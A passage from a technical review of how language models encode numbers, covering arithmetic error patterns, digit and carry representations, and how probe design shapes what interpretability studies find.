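The repeating patterns survived all these changes, even the one in the last row, which keeps only the frequency of each number. Frequency alone therefore explains the patterns but not the grouping by last digit, which needs the surrounding words, other numbers, or preferably both.

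The training text was not sufficient either. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger repeating patterns than the transformer after training on the same text, but its probes performed at chance. Adding shortcut connections between its layers raised kappa to 39%. The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. The transformer reached 85% with one and 72% with another.

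Training on arithmetic can also lead a model to place numbers in order. In nine-digit addition, the models handled numbers in blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is a sum that starts again from 0 after 999. This favours periodic features. In three-digit addition, the whole answer is a single token and nothing wraps around. There, the features varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. The periods also depended on the number base, with models trained on base-15 addition developing groups with periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

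### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction that the others do not make |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with weight decay | Arbitrary symbols fall on one line, with wider gaps at the ends, and do not do so without weight decay |
| Words that occur together | Cyclic sets form circles and sets with two ends form rippled curves, even if members of the set never occur together |
| Frequency | The widest gaps move to the large numbers if the training data make them the most common |
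| Multi-digit arithmetic | The periods change with the number base |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. The first two predict errors on neighbouring values, so we can't use those errors to determine which kind of training produced the order. Periodic features would instead make errors of ten more common than errors of one, as in a generalised helix whose circles all have the same radius.

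## Do language models' wrong numbers lie near the right value or near the right digits?

When language models add numbers, errors of 10 are often more common than errors of 1. Levy and Geva made the fullest attempt to infer from such errors how a model encodes numbers, in a study first posted in 2024 and published in April 2025. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals of up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made few mistakes on sums this short, but when it added 15 or more numbers, most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

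In a second task, Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Pairs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,491 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,491 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,410 | 356 | 8% |

If the model stored each number as a noisy value, 121 and 122 should be much harder to compare than 121 and 921. Levy and Geva found neither this difference nor the bell-shaped scatter of sums they expect from a stored value, so they proposed that the model stores each digit separately.

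The comparisons are strong evidence against a model that relies only on a noisy value. On a linear or logarithmic scale, noise that sometimes reverses the order of two numbers a few units apart would almost never reverse numbers hundreds apart. But the error rate for hundreds is 2.6 times the rate for tens, and the rates should be equal if all three digits were equally noisy. One possible reason is that about a fifth of the hundreds pairs compare a two-digit number with a three-digit one, such as 21 and 121. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a break at 100 in how another model, GPT-J, represents numbers.

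The pair counts also suggest that each pair appeared in only one order, so a preference for the first or second number could have affected the error rates. Because the table pools all differences within a digit, it doesn't show whether 121 and 131 are harder to compare than 121 and 191. That comparison would test whether the code is graded within a single digit.

### Chance and noisy values

Chance cannot explain the errors. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999, 9.9% would miss the true sum by a multiple of 10, and 2.7% would differ from it in a single digit. A preference for round answers would not raise the first figure much, because if the last digits of the true sums are evenly spread, an answer unrelated to the true sum has the right last digit one time in ten, whatever endings the model prefers.

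The 80% figure for single-digit errors is weaker evidence against a value code than it looks, because a value code can produce a rate that high too. Levy and Geva put the model's accuracy on sums of seven two-digit numbers at about 50%. If the model stored values along a straight line, with enough noise to make half the answers wrong, 91% of the errors would be off by one, and 90% of those would change only the units digit. With off-by-two errors included, about 89% would change a single digit. The evidence against a plain value code is therefore which digit changes.

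Even errors in the tens digit don't rule out a stored value. Suppose a model stores a noisy value on a line and, separately, a reliable last digit, and answers with the number closest to the noisy value that has this last digit. All its errors are then multiples of 10, mostly 10 itself, and larger errors become rarer, following a bell curve. If half its answers are wrong, about 89% of the errors again change only one digit. To distinguish this code from one with three independent digits, we would need to compare how often errors of 90, 100 and 110 occur. Errors of 100 are far more common than the other two if the digits are independent, but not if the model stores a value on a line.

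GPT-J seems to use a mixture of this kind. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 19.5% wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large. The model's scores for the possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also scored highly. The scores also tended to be lower for larger numbers, which explains why answers 10 too small were more common. These errors therefore seem to arise when the model reads the answer from the generalised helix, which includes a line for the value.

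The line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time. The line does poorly because an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical deviation of 1.6 for each number, so the sum of two positions falls within 0.5 of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

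### Errors in the carry

A carrying mistake can also put a sum off by 10 or 100. When a model adds seven numbers, the units column can total anything from 0 to 63, so the carry ranges from 0 to 6. Carrying 2 instead of 3 makes the answer 10 too small, even if the model read and stored every number correctly.

Levy and Geva's own example shows that carrying errors explain some wrong answers but not others. In 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the units add up to 23. Carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 823, one of the wrong answers they describe as likely. Their other example, 633, would need a carry of −1 into the hundreds, but misreading 324 as 124 would also produce it.

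Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the carry explanation in GPT-J. If the model had dropped carries, answers that were too small by 10 should have been more common when the units digits summed to 10 or more. They found no significant difference and rejected the explanation. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-J does not drop carries when adding two numbers, but it does not settle whether Llama 3 8B drops them when adding seven. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the related model Llama-3.1-8B adds in a partly different way than GPT-J.

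*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models that get long sums wrong in another way, by adding one number twice or leaving one out. One model counted a 48 twice and answered 640 instead of 592. The answer is then off by the number that was repeated or left out, so only about one in ten of these errors would be a multiple of 10.

| Source of the error | Errors that are multiples of 10 | Errors of 100, compared with 90 and 110 | What else it predicts |
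|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noisy digits | common | much more common | no dependence on carries |
| Noisy value and reliable last digit | all | about equally common | larger errors steadily rarer |
| Wrong carry | common | much more common | errors where a column total is near a multiple of 10 |
| Skipped or repeated number | about 10% | about equally common | the error equals a number in the sum |

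### Looking for the digits inside the model

Since several processes can produce the same errors, Levy and Geva also examined the representations. Their circular probes recovered all the digits of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In other bases, accuracy typically stayed below 20%, though it was higher in base 5. A probe that represented the whole value on a single circle of 2,000 steps found the exact number in fewer than 1% of cases.

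The low score for the whole value doesn't show that the models have no representation of it. On a circle of radius 1 with ten steps, a point can move by 0.31 before it is closer to the next digit. With 2,000 steps, the limit is 0.0016, about 200 times smaller. A rough value could therefore be present and still fail this test almost every time. Levy and Geva also mention earlier work in which linear probes gave estimates that correlated highly with the value but were rarely exact.

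They then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce the answer 325. They did this for every digit of every number from 0 to 999.

The answer matched the target exactly in 10% to 15% of cases. Results counted as "close" if they were no further from the target than one step of the flipped digit, which is roughly 315 to 335 for a target of 325 with a flipped tens digit. About half the results were close. The only chance baseline reported is 0.1%, the probability that a random number matches the target exactly, so the close results need a separate baseline.

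| Flipped digit | Exact | "Close" | "Close" if the answer is a random number | "Close" if only the flipped digit is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% | 28% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% | 28% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% | 28% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because an intervention might scramble one digit and leave the others alone, which would hit the exact target 10% of the time. Exact results are no better than chance for the tens digit and only slightly better for the other two, while close results are well above chance for all three.

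The near misses also suggest that the code is graded within a digit. When Levy and Geva flipped the units digit, 15% of the answers were exactly right and another 35% were off by one. If the remaining 85% had been spread evenly over the other nine digits, only 17% would have been off by one. So a code can store each digit separately and still place 4 close to 3 and 5. The evidence is weaker for the hundreds, where an answer counts as close even if its tens and units have changed.

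Levy and Geva also intervened forcefully, multiplying the flipped component by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. The intervention would have left any redundant representations of the number unchanged, which could explain why so few answers were exact.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found further evidence that models process digits separately. They identified groups of neurons that each handle one digit position, and intervening on a group selectively changed the answer's digit at that position. They found such groups both in models that read numbers digit by digit and in models that read a multi-digit number as one token.

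### A graded carry between separate digits

Later studies of addition attribute much of the noise to the carry. Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, for example, depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models look only one column ahead. Here the tens add up to 9, so a model that ignores the units can't determine whether there is a carry. If it omits the carry, it writes 3 instead of 4, an error of 100.

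In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the first digit of the answer was most often wrong when the tens digits summed to 9. Probes found little information about the answer's units digit when these models wrote the hundreds digit.

The numerical fit is less exact than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They predicted 97.4% accuracy on the first digit and measured between 94.6% and 98.0%. But their prediction treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total, with a probability of 10%. Guessing whenever the total is 9 gives 95% accuracy overall, so in three of the four measurements the models did better than the rule allows.

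Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe the carry as a graded quantity. To find the carry into a column, they divide the total of the next column to the right by 10, that of the column after it by 100, and so on, and add up the results. Rounding down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, this is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model holds this quantity with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ before rounding, the probability of an error is approximately

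P(wrong carry) = Φ(−δ/σ) + Φ(−(1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part after the decimal point. With σ = 0.05, the model would get the carry in 147 + 255 wrong 34% of the time. In 147 + 293 the quantity is 1.40, far from a whole number, and the model would almost never fail. As Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) recount in *Close enough?*, errors in ten-digit additions did cluster where the quantity was near a whole number.

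In this account, the network stores each digit separately, but the carry between digits is graded. An error in the carry puts a single output digit off by one, which can change the value by 10, 100 or 1,000 even when the stored digits contain no noise.

The two accounts disagree about sums such as 151 + 252 = 403. The tens digits add up to exactly 10, so looking one column ahead determines the carry. Under the graded account, however, the quantity is 1.03, and with σ = 0.05 the model would fail 27% of the time.

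Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, come close to testing this difference on larger models. They gave one open model and several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 10,000 additions of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. They classed a wrong answer as a close carry error if its leftmost wrong digit was one too high next to a column that totalled 9, or one too low next to a column that totalled 10. They estimate that about 20% of columns total 9 or 10, so a random wrong digit would meet the definition only about 2% of the time.

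Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of this kind. But the column totals include any carry from the right, so a total of 10 can be 5 + 5 or 5 + 4 plus a carry. The outgoing carry is uncertain only in the second case for a model that looks one column ahead, while both cases are near the boundary in Wen and colleagues' account. Counting the mistakes in each case separately would show which account fits better.

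Most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead came from misaligning the two numbers, as if the models had added 5,555,550 and 123,456 rather than 555,555 and 123,456. The two kinds of error together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In sums of numbers with 40 to 80 digits, most models had two clusters of errors, one with only a few wrong characters and one with very many. A misaligned answer is far from the right one in both value and digits, even if the model stored every digit perfectly.

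### Multiplication and the parity of digits

Bolton and colleagues looked for the same carry errors in multiplication, using 16,991 problems and five small open models. A constant error rate fitted Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit multiplications better than the formula for noisy carries did. Instead, 92.7% of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits had the same parity as the right digit (both even or both odd). Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

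They also computed a baseline from how often the model gave each digit in each column. For the tens it was again about 44%, but for the units it was 79.1%, because three quarters of the products are even and the model wrote mostly even units digits. The observed 89.8% for the units is therefore only 10.7 percentage points above this baseline.

In the tens column, at most 7.3% of the wrong digits can be neighbours of the right one, because neighbours always differ in parity. If errors were evenly spread, about 20% would be neighbours, so neighbouring digits are less common than an even spread would produce. This pattern would arise if the network stored digits on a circle with an additional axis for parity. On a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.62 apart and digits two steps apart are 1.18 apart. If odd and even digits are also separated by more than 1.0 along another axis, 4 is closer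 to 2 and 6 than to 3 and 5.

This geometry is only a possibility, because Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the model, and the way it multiplies could produce the pattern too. The effect also varies greatly between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
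| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Even within Qwen3.5-2B, how close the wrong digits are to the right ones depends on the column. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, compared with 85% in the hundred-thousands column.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off from the true product by only 1.1% on average. Bolton and colleagues see this as consistent with a representation of approximate magnitude. But a model that stores only digits and makes most of its errors in the low-order ones would also stay close in value, since writing 2,540 instead of 2,500 is an error of 1.6%.

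### Similarity judgements

Models can also judge how similar two numbers are, which avoids arithmetic. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with two measures. One is numerical similarity, which amounts to the smaller number divided by the larger, so 50 and 100 have a similarity of 0.5. The other is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one number into the other.

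On average, the numerical measure explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance 21%, and both together 73%. The separate figures sum to more than 73% because numbers that are close in value often share digits. The numerical measure explained 65% and edit distance 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, compared with 41% and 31% when it marked them as strings of text.

These ratings show a mixture of value and digits, but the digit part differs from the circles that Levy and Geva describe. Edit distance is the same from 100 to 200 as from 100 to 900, so it is categorical within each digit. Marjieh and colleagues did not test a measure in which 1 is closer to 2 than to 9.

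In a practical test, the prompt asked for a compound at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. 791 is much closer in value, but 685 shares two digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 37% of such cases, the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 11%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

Marjieh and colleagues attribute the errors to a bias towards shared digits. This is uncertain for the smallest model, because guessing between two tubes would be wrong 50% of the time. A model that handles five-digit numbers poorly and defaults to the first tube would also be wrong about half the time. Testing the model on choices where both tubes share equally many digits with the target would show how often it fails for reasons other than this bias.

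### Tokens and training

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects its errors but does not explain all of them. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so nothing in its input or output forces it to treat 833 as an 8 and two 3s, yet it still made digit errors. Gemma-4-E2B tokenizes each digit separately, as the Qwen models do, but its errors did not preserve parity. Bolton and colleagues also found no parity effect in Llama-3.2-3B when they put spaces between the digits so that it would process them one at a time. They caution that both models may have been too inaccurate to show the effect.

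How a number is split into tokens matters more when the number is long. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found that it added more accurately when no digits were left over. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places, the size of a full token, so a slip of one token can cause an error by a factor of 1,000. For the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to treat each digit as a separate token, the shift was usually one place.

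A model may also compare tokens instead of values. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 this way. The model may compare the parts after the decimal point, "11" and "9", as whole numbers. Since 11 is greater than 9, this mistake would occur even with a perfect graded code for whole numbers.

Changing the training objective can also change the size of the errors. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) compares standard training with an objective that takes numerical values into account, using school-level word problems. The new objective reduced very large errors from 331 to 283 and raised near misses from 32 to 41, though the rise in near misses is small enough to be chance. The drop in very large errors is more substantial, but it could come from a change in how the model chooses its answers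 rather than in how it stores numbers.

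## Does a probe find the order or put it there?

A probe reads the quantity from a model's internal activity, so its errors depend on how the researcher built the probe, not on how the model chooses its answers. A regression probe outputs one number, which the researcher rounds, so its near misses fall on neighbouring values. A classifier gives every value its own weight vector and picks the value with the highest score, so its errors can fall on any value. A circular probe outputs an angle, which makes 9 a neighbour of 0.

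### Three confusion matrices from the same vectors

Take ten digits in a one-hot code, where all pairs are equally far apart, and add noise of s = 0.25 to every unit. The classifier simply picks the most active unit. The regression probe with the smallest weights that are right for all ten averages is

ŷ = 4.5 + Σ (v − 4.5) xᵥ

where xᵥ is the activity of the unit for digit v. The circular probe weights the same units by cos(2πv/10) for one coordinate and sin(2πv/10) for the other, then reads off the angle. The table shows how often each probe gives each answer, in percent, when the true digit is 0 or 4.

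| Probe, true digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 0 | 98 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Classifier, 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 98 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Regression, 0 | 59 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression, 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Circular, 0 | 42 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
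| Circular, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 42 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The vectors have no order, and only the classifier's errors reflect this. The regression probe produces a band along the diagonal, and the circular probe produces a band that continues from 9 to 0. Both orders come from the researcher's labels. These two probes are also far less accurate because they add up the noise of all ten units. For the regression probe, the summed noise has a standard deviation of 2.3 steps.

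Testing a probe on values left out of its training exposes the problem. If each digit has its own unit and the researcher leaves out 9, the unit for 9 gets no weight, and the regression probe predicts about 4, the average of the other digits, when given a 9. If the digits lay on a line, the probe would extend the line and predict 9.

### High correlations, inexact values

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early probing study, reported that two common word-embedding methods, GloVe and word2vec, accurately represent the size of numbers up to 1,000. BERT, a language model that splits words into pieces, was less exact.

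Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, turned to the hidden layers of larger models. They gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and fitted a regression probe to the logarithm of each number:

log₂(x) ≈ w · h + b

Here h is the vector at one layer, and w and b are the probe's weights. At every layer, the estimates correlated very highly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them.

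Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the models use a non-linear code that a linear probe can't read well, or they store numbers imprecisely. A small neural network probe did no better than the linear one, so they concluded that the code is linear or nearly so. However, they tested only one kind of non-linear probe, and it still had to output a single number.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the numbers span a wide range. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that detects only how many digits a number has would reach an R² of 0.99. The probe on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B behaved somewhat like this, giving numbers of the same length similar estimates whatever their value. The estimates were much closer to the true values in the middle layers. But even an R² of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about 21%, and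 only 4% of the estimates would be within 1%.

Principal component analysis uses no labels, so it doesn't supply an order. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) applied it to the embeddings of eight versions of ALBERT, an older language model. Numerals and number words from 0 to 20 formed two separate clusters, but the values generally increased in the same direction in both. Larger numbers lay closer together, as on a logarithmic scale. The numbers up to 100 formed a horseshoe, with round numbers nearer the middle. On the main axis for "first" to "tenth", the words were in order up to "seventh", but the last three were close together and often out of order.

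*Numeracy in Large Language Models* cites an older, conflicting result in which successive integers did not fall in order when researchers projected standard number embeddings onto their principal components. The embeddings may still contain the order. The first principal components capture the most variation, so if the embeddings vary more with the last digit than with the value, the value may appear only on a later component.

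### A probe made of waves

If number representations contain waves, a probe should look for waves. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built such a probe for the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. For each candidate number n, the sinusoidal probe computes

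score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

where x is the embedding and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. W_in reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out converts the waves into the same 100-dimensional space. The dot product measures how well the two match, and the probe answers with the number that has the highest score. In training, the probe learns only W_in and W_out.

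Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe on numbers it had not seen in training, making it choose among all thousand. It identified almost every number in nearly all the models. For Llama 3 1B, they list only four misread numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), an accuracy of 99.6%. Linear, logarithmic and binary probes did worse. When they randomly reassigned the embeddings to the wrong numbers, accuracy fell to zero, so the regularity is in the embeddings and not in the probe.

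The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A low probe score can therefore mean that the probe was built for the wrong pattern.

These results undermine the argument that, because linear probes rarely recover a number's exact value, models must store numbers imprecisely. However, Zhu and colleagues examined hidden layers, with numbers of up to ten digits spread over several tokens, whereas Kadlčík and colleagues examined the vector a model looks up for a single token, which is the same every time. A lookup table could identify the number from that vector perfectly even if all the vectors were random, so their result shows that the embeddings follow a regular pattern but gives little evidence of how much noise the later layers add.

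Near-perfect accuracy also does not mean that the code is graded. Three circles with periods of 7, 11 and 13 steps can identify every number from 0 to 999. If each circle has a radius of 1, the codes for neighbouring numbers are 1.14 apart, while the codes for numbers that differ by 77 can be only 0.48 apart. A sinusoidal probe could read this code perfectly, but with added noise, its errors would more often be off by 77 than by 1.

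Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether misread numbers cause arithmetic mistakes. In their additions, which used numbers from 1 to 499, the only input that the probe misread for Llama 3 1B was the number 4. It appeared in 0.4% of all pairs but in 4.6% of those the model got wrong. In subtraction, misread numbers were no more common among the errors, appearing in 0.6% of all pairs and 0.4% of the wrong ones. When they altered the four misread embeddings to fit the waves, errors in additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that at least some of these embeddings really were irregular, though the test is small.

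### The same waves in other layers and models

*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to hidden layers and compared model families. A later version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, appeared at ICML in 2026. The researchers placed numbers in recipes, dates, medical codes and word problems, and held back 100 numbers for testing. In most of these tests, the sinusoidal probe identified more than 90% of the numbers, and most of the low scores came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on all layers but one was 95% to 100% accurate on the omitted layer, provided that layer was not the first or last.

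Štefánik and colleagues also report that all eight models they compared share the same 63 strongest frequencies, but they chose 63 because it was the largest number for which all the models agreed completely. The better evidence is that the distances between number embeddings were more similar across models than the distances between randomly chosen tokens.

The choice of probe also mattered for numbers that span several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the latest token also carries the earlier pieces. The sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99% accuracy, while results from TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for decoding hidden layers, suggested that models lose such pieces within two tokens. Training data mattered too, since probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic questions, but probes trained only on arithmetic did much worse on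 ordinary text.

Štefánik and colleagues found an error that apparently comes from the probe itself. They improved the probe by making its frequencies learnable, then tested it on the days of the week and the months, holding out one item at a time. In every model, it got six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months right, missing only the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. If the representation of Monday had been unusual, the error should have stayed with Monday. They suspect that the probe's formula has a blind spot at zero, the number it assigns to the first item.

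### Lines, circles and classes in the same activity

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared several probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, and each probe used the same activity vectors at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer. A linear regression probe did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, a classifier and a small neural network all reached about 92% in the last few layers.

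A circular representation alone could make a linear probe fail. All the correct answers were between 200 and 999, so the first digit ran from 2 to 9. If these eight digits are placed on a ten-step circle without noise, the best linear regression probe decodes 3, 5, 6 and 8 correctly, but decodes 2 and 4 as 3, and 7 and 9 as 8. Half of its answers are wrong, each by one, yet its estimates correlate at 0.94 with the true digits. A researcher who saw only this confusion matrix might attribute the errors to noise along a number line, although the digits were placed on a circle without noise.

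The success of the circular probe does not prove that the digits lie on a complete circle. Because no correct answer is 0 or 1, 9 and 2 are three steps apart on the circle, and an open horseshoe would give much the same result. The errors are also too few to show much about the code. Sun and colleagues tested 240 sums, so an accuracy of 92% leaves only about 19 errors. In word problems, the circular probe reached about 85% and the classifier 92%, but with 137 test cases the difference is only about ten answers.

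A circular probe can also fail on digits that a classifier could separate. *Convergent Evolution* points out that the probe projects the vectors onto a plane, while a linear classifier for ten digits can use up to nine dimensions. If the digits form a simplex, for example, they are all easy to separate, but projecting them onto a plane combines the noise of many units.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's generalised helix can explain why several probes work on the same model. A regression probe mainly reads the line that represents a number's value, a circular probe reads one of the helix's circles, and a sinusoidal probe can combine them. These probes would produce different confusion matrices. The regression probe would confuse neighbouring numbers, a probe for the period-10 circle would confuse numbers with neighbouring last digits, and a sinusoidal probe would make few errors of either kind unless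 the noise was strong.

*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026) argues that the geometry is not a continuous scale. The study examines embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn text into vectors. Linear probes reconstructed the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, but the main principal components explained only a small share of the variance. Both measures got worse as the numbers had more decimal places.

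The small share of variance is weak evidence against continuity, because a continuous curve can bend through many dimensions. In a helix with one line and four circles, all with equal variance, no axis has much more than a fifth of the total over the range 0 to 999, even though the vector changes smoothly with the number. The effect of decimal places is more informative. Adding digits can change a number's text a lot and its value very little, so it should hardly affect a pure value code. The result fits a mixed code, with a line for the value alongside many features of the written form.

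### A jump where numbers gain a digit

One such feature is the number of digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether the distance between 9 and 10, or between 99 and 100, is larger than a smooth scale would predict. In psychology, categorical perception means that people distinguish two stimuli more easily when a category boundary lies between them.

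Cacioli averaged the vectors for each number over four sentences and measured the distances between the averages, which avoids training a probe. He then compared these distances with two templates:

smooth: |ln a − ln b|

with a jump: |ln a − ln b| + 1 if a and b lie on opposite sides of the boundary

Cacioli measured fit with a rank correlation, which depends only on how a template orders the pairs from closest to furthest apart. For the boundary at 10, he used the numbers 4 to 20. In all six models, the jump improved the fit at every middle layer used in his main analysis, but not in the early and late layers. Averaged over the middle layers, the correlation rose by 0.023 to 0.087, depending on the model. For the boundary at 100, he used 13 numbers between 70 and 130, and the gains were 0.162 to 0.476.

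The added jump is always 1.0, but the smooth distances span a range of 1.61 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so the jump is more than twice as large relative to that range at 100. This difference does not explain the larger gain at 100, because the measure uses only ranks. At both boundaries, a jump of 1.0 already ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that does not, so a larger jump would not change the gain. The table shows the gain that several simple patterns of distances would produce, assuming that the 13 numbers around 100 are evenly spaced.

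| Distances in the model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the smooth template | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Exactly the template with a jump | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Two categories and no order within them | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| The pattern with the largest possible gain | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| Cacioli's six models | +0.02 to +0.09 | +0.16 to +0.48 |

The two columns are almost the same for every simple pattern, so the fixed jump cannot explain the difference between the boundaries. The control at 150, which used numbers from 130 to 170, supports this. The smooth distances there span only 0.27 and the jump is relatively even larger, but the gains were only 0.012 to 0.042.

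The table also shows that a larger gain does not necessarily mean a larger jump. A model that matched the jump template perfectly would gain only 0.04. Larger gains occur when neither template fits well but the division into two groups fits better than the logarithm. This happened at 100, where the smooth template's best correlation in any layer was between 0.14 and 0.44, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 at 10. The jump can add at most 0.07 when the smooth template correlates at 0.92, but up to 0.27 when it correlates at 0.30.

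Three of the six gains at 100 are above 0.30, which is impossible if the numbers are evenly spaced. If many of the numbers are close to 100, the limit on the gain can exceed 0.7, because the smooth template then ranks many pairs across the boundary among the closest. In that case, the choice of numbers could explain part of the larger effect. Using the same proportional spacing at both boundaries would make the comparison fairer.

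The evidence for some kind of jump is stronger than the evidence for its size. At 15, where no digit is added, the jump template fitted worse than the smooth one in all six models, as expected for a graded code. The jump template's small gains at 150 are less clear-cut, and Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may still have some influence there. A simpler measure, which needs no template, is the distance from 9 to 10. It was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average distance between other neighbours, while a logarithmic scale would make it only 1.05 times.

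A model does not need an extra token to produce this jump. Llama 3 uses one token for 9 and one for 10, and both Llama models showed the jump, though their gains at 10 were among the smallest. The extra character could matter, as could differences in how texts use one-digit and two-digit numbers.

### Temperatures and nonsense words

To test whether meaning alone can create a jump, Cacioli used temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The jump template fitted worse than the smooth one in all six models. Cacioli takes this as strong evidence that the written form matters more than the category. But the written form also changes within this range, since temperatures lose their minus sign at zero and gain a digit at 10 and 100. These changes could hide a small jump at 22°C. In four of the six models, the jump template also fitted somewhat less badly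 at 22°C than at an arbitrary boundary of 43°C.

Another control replaced the numbers with 17 nonsense words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave no information about their order, the gains were between −0.023 and +0.004. When it stated the order, they were between +0.004 and +0.017, well below most of the gains for real numbers. Cacioli concludes that order alone creates only a weak jump and that the written form of numbers amplifies it.

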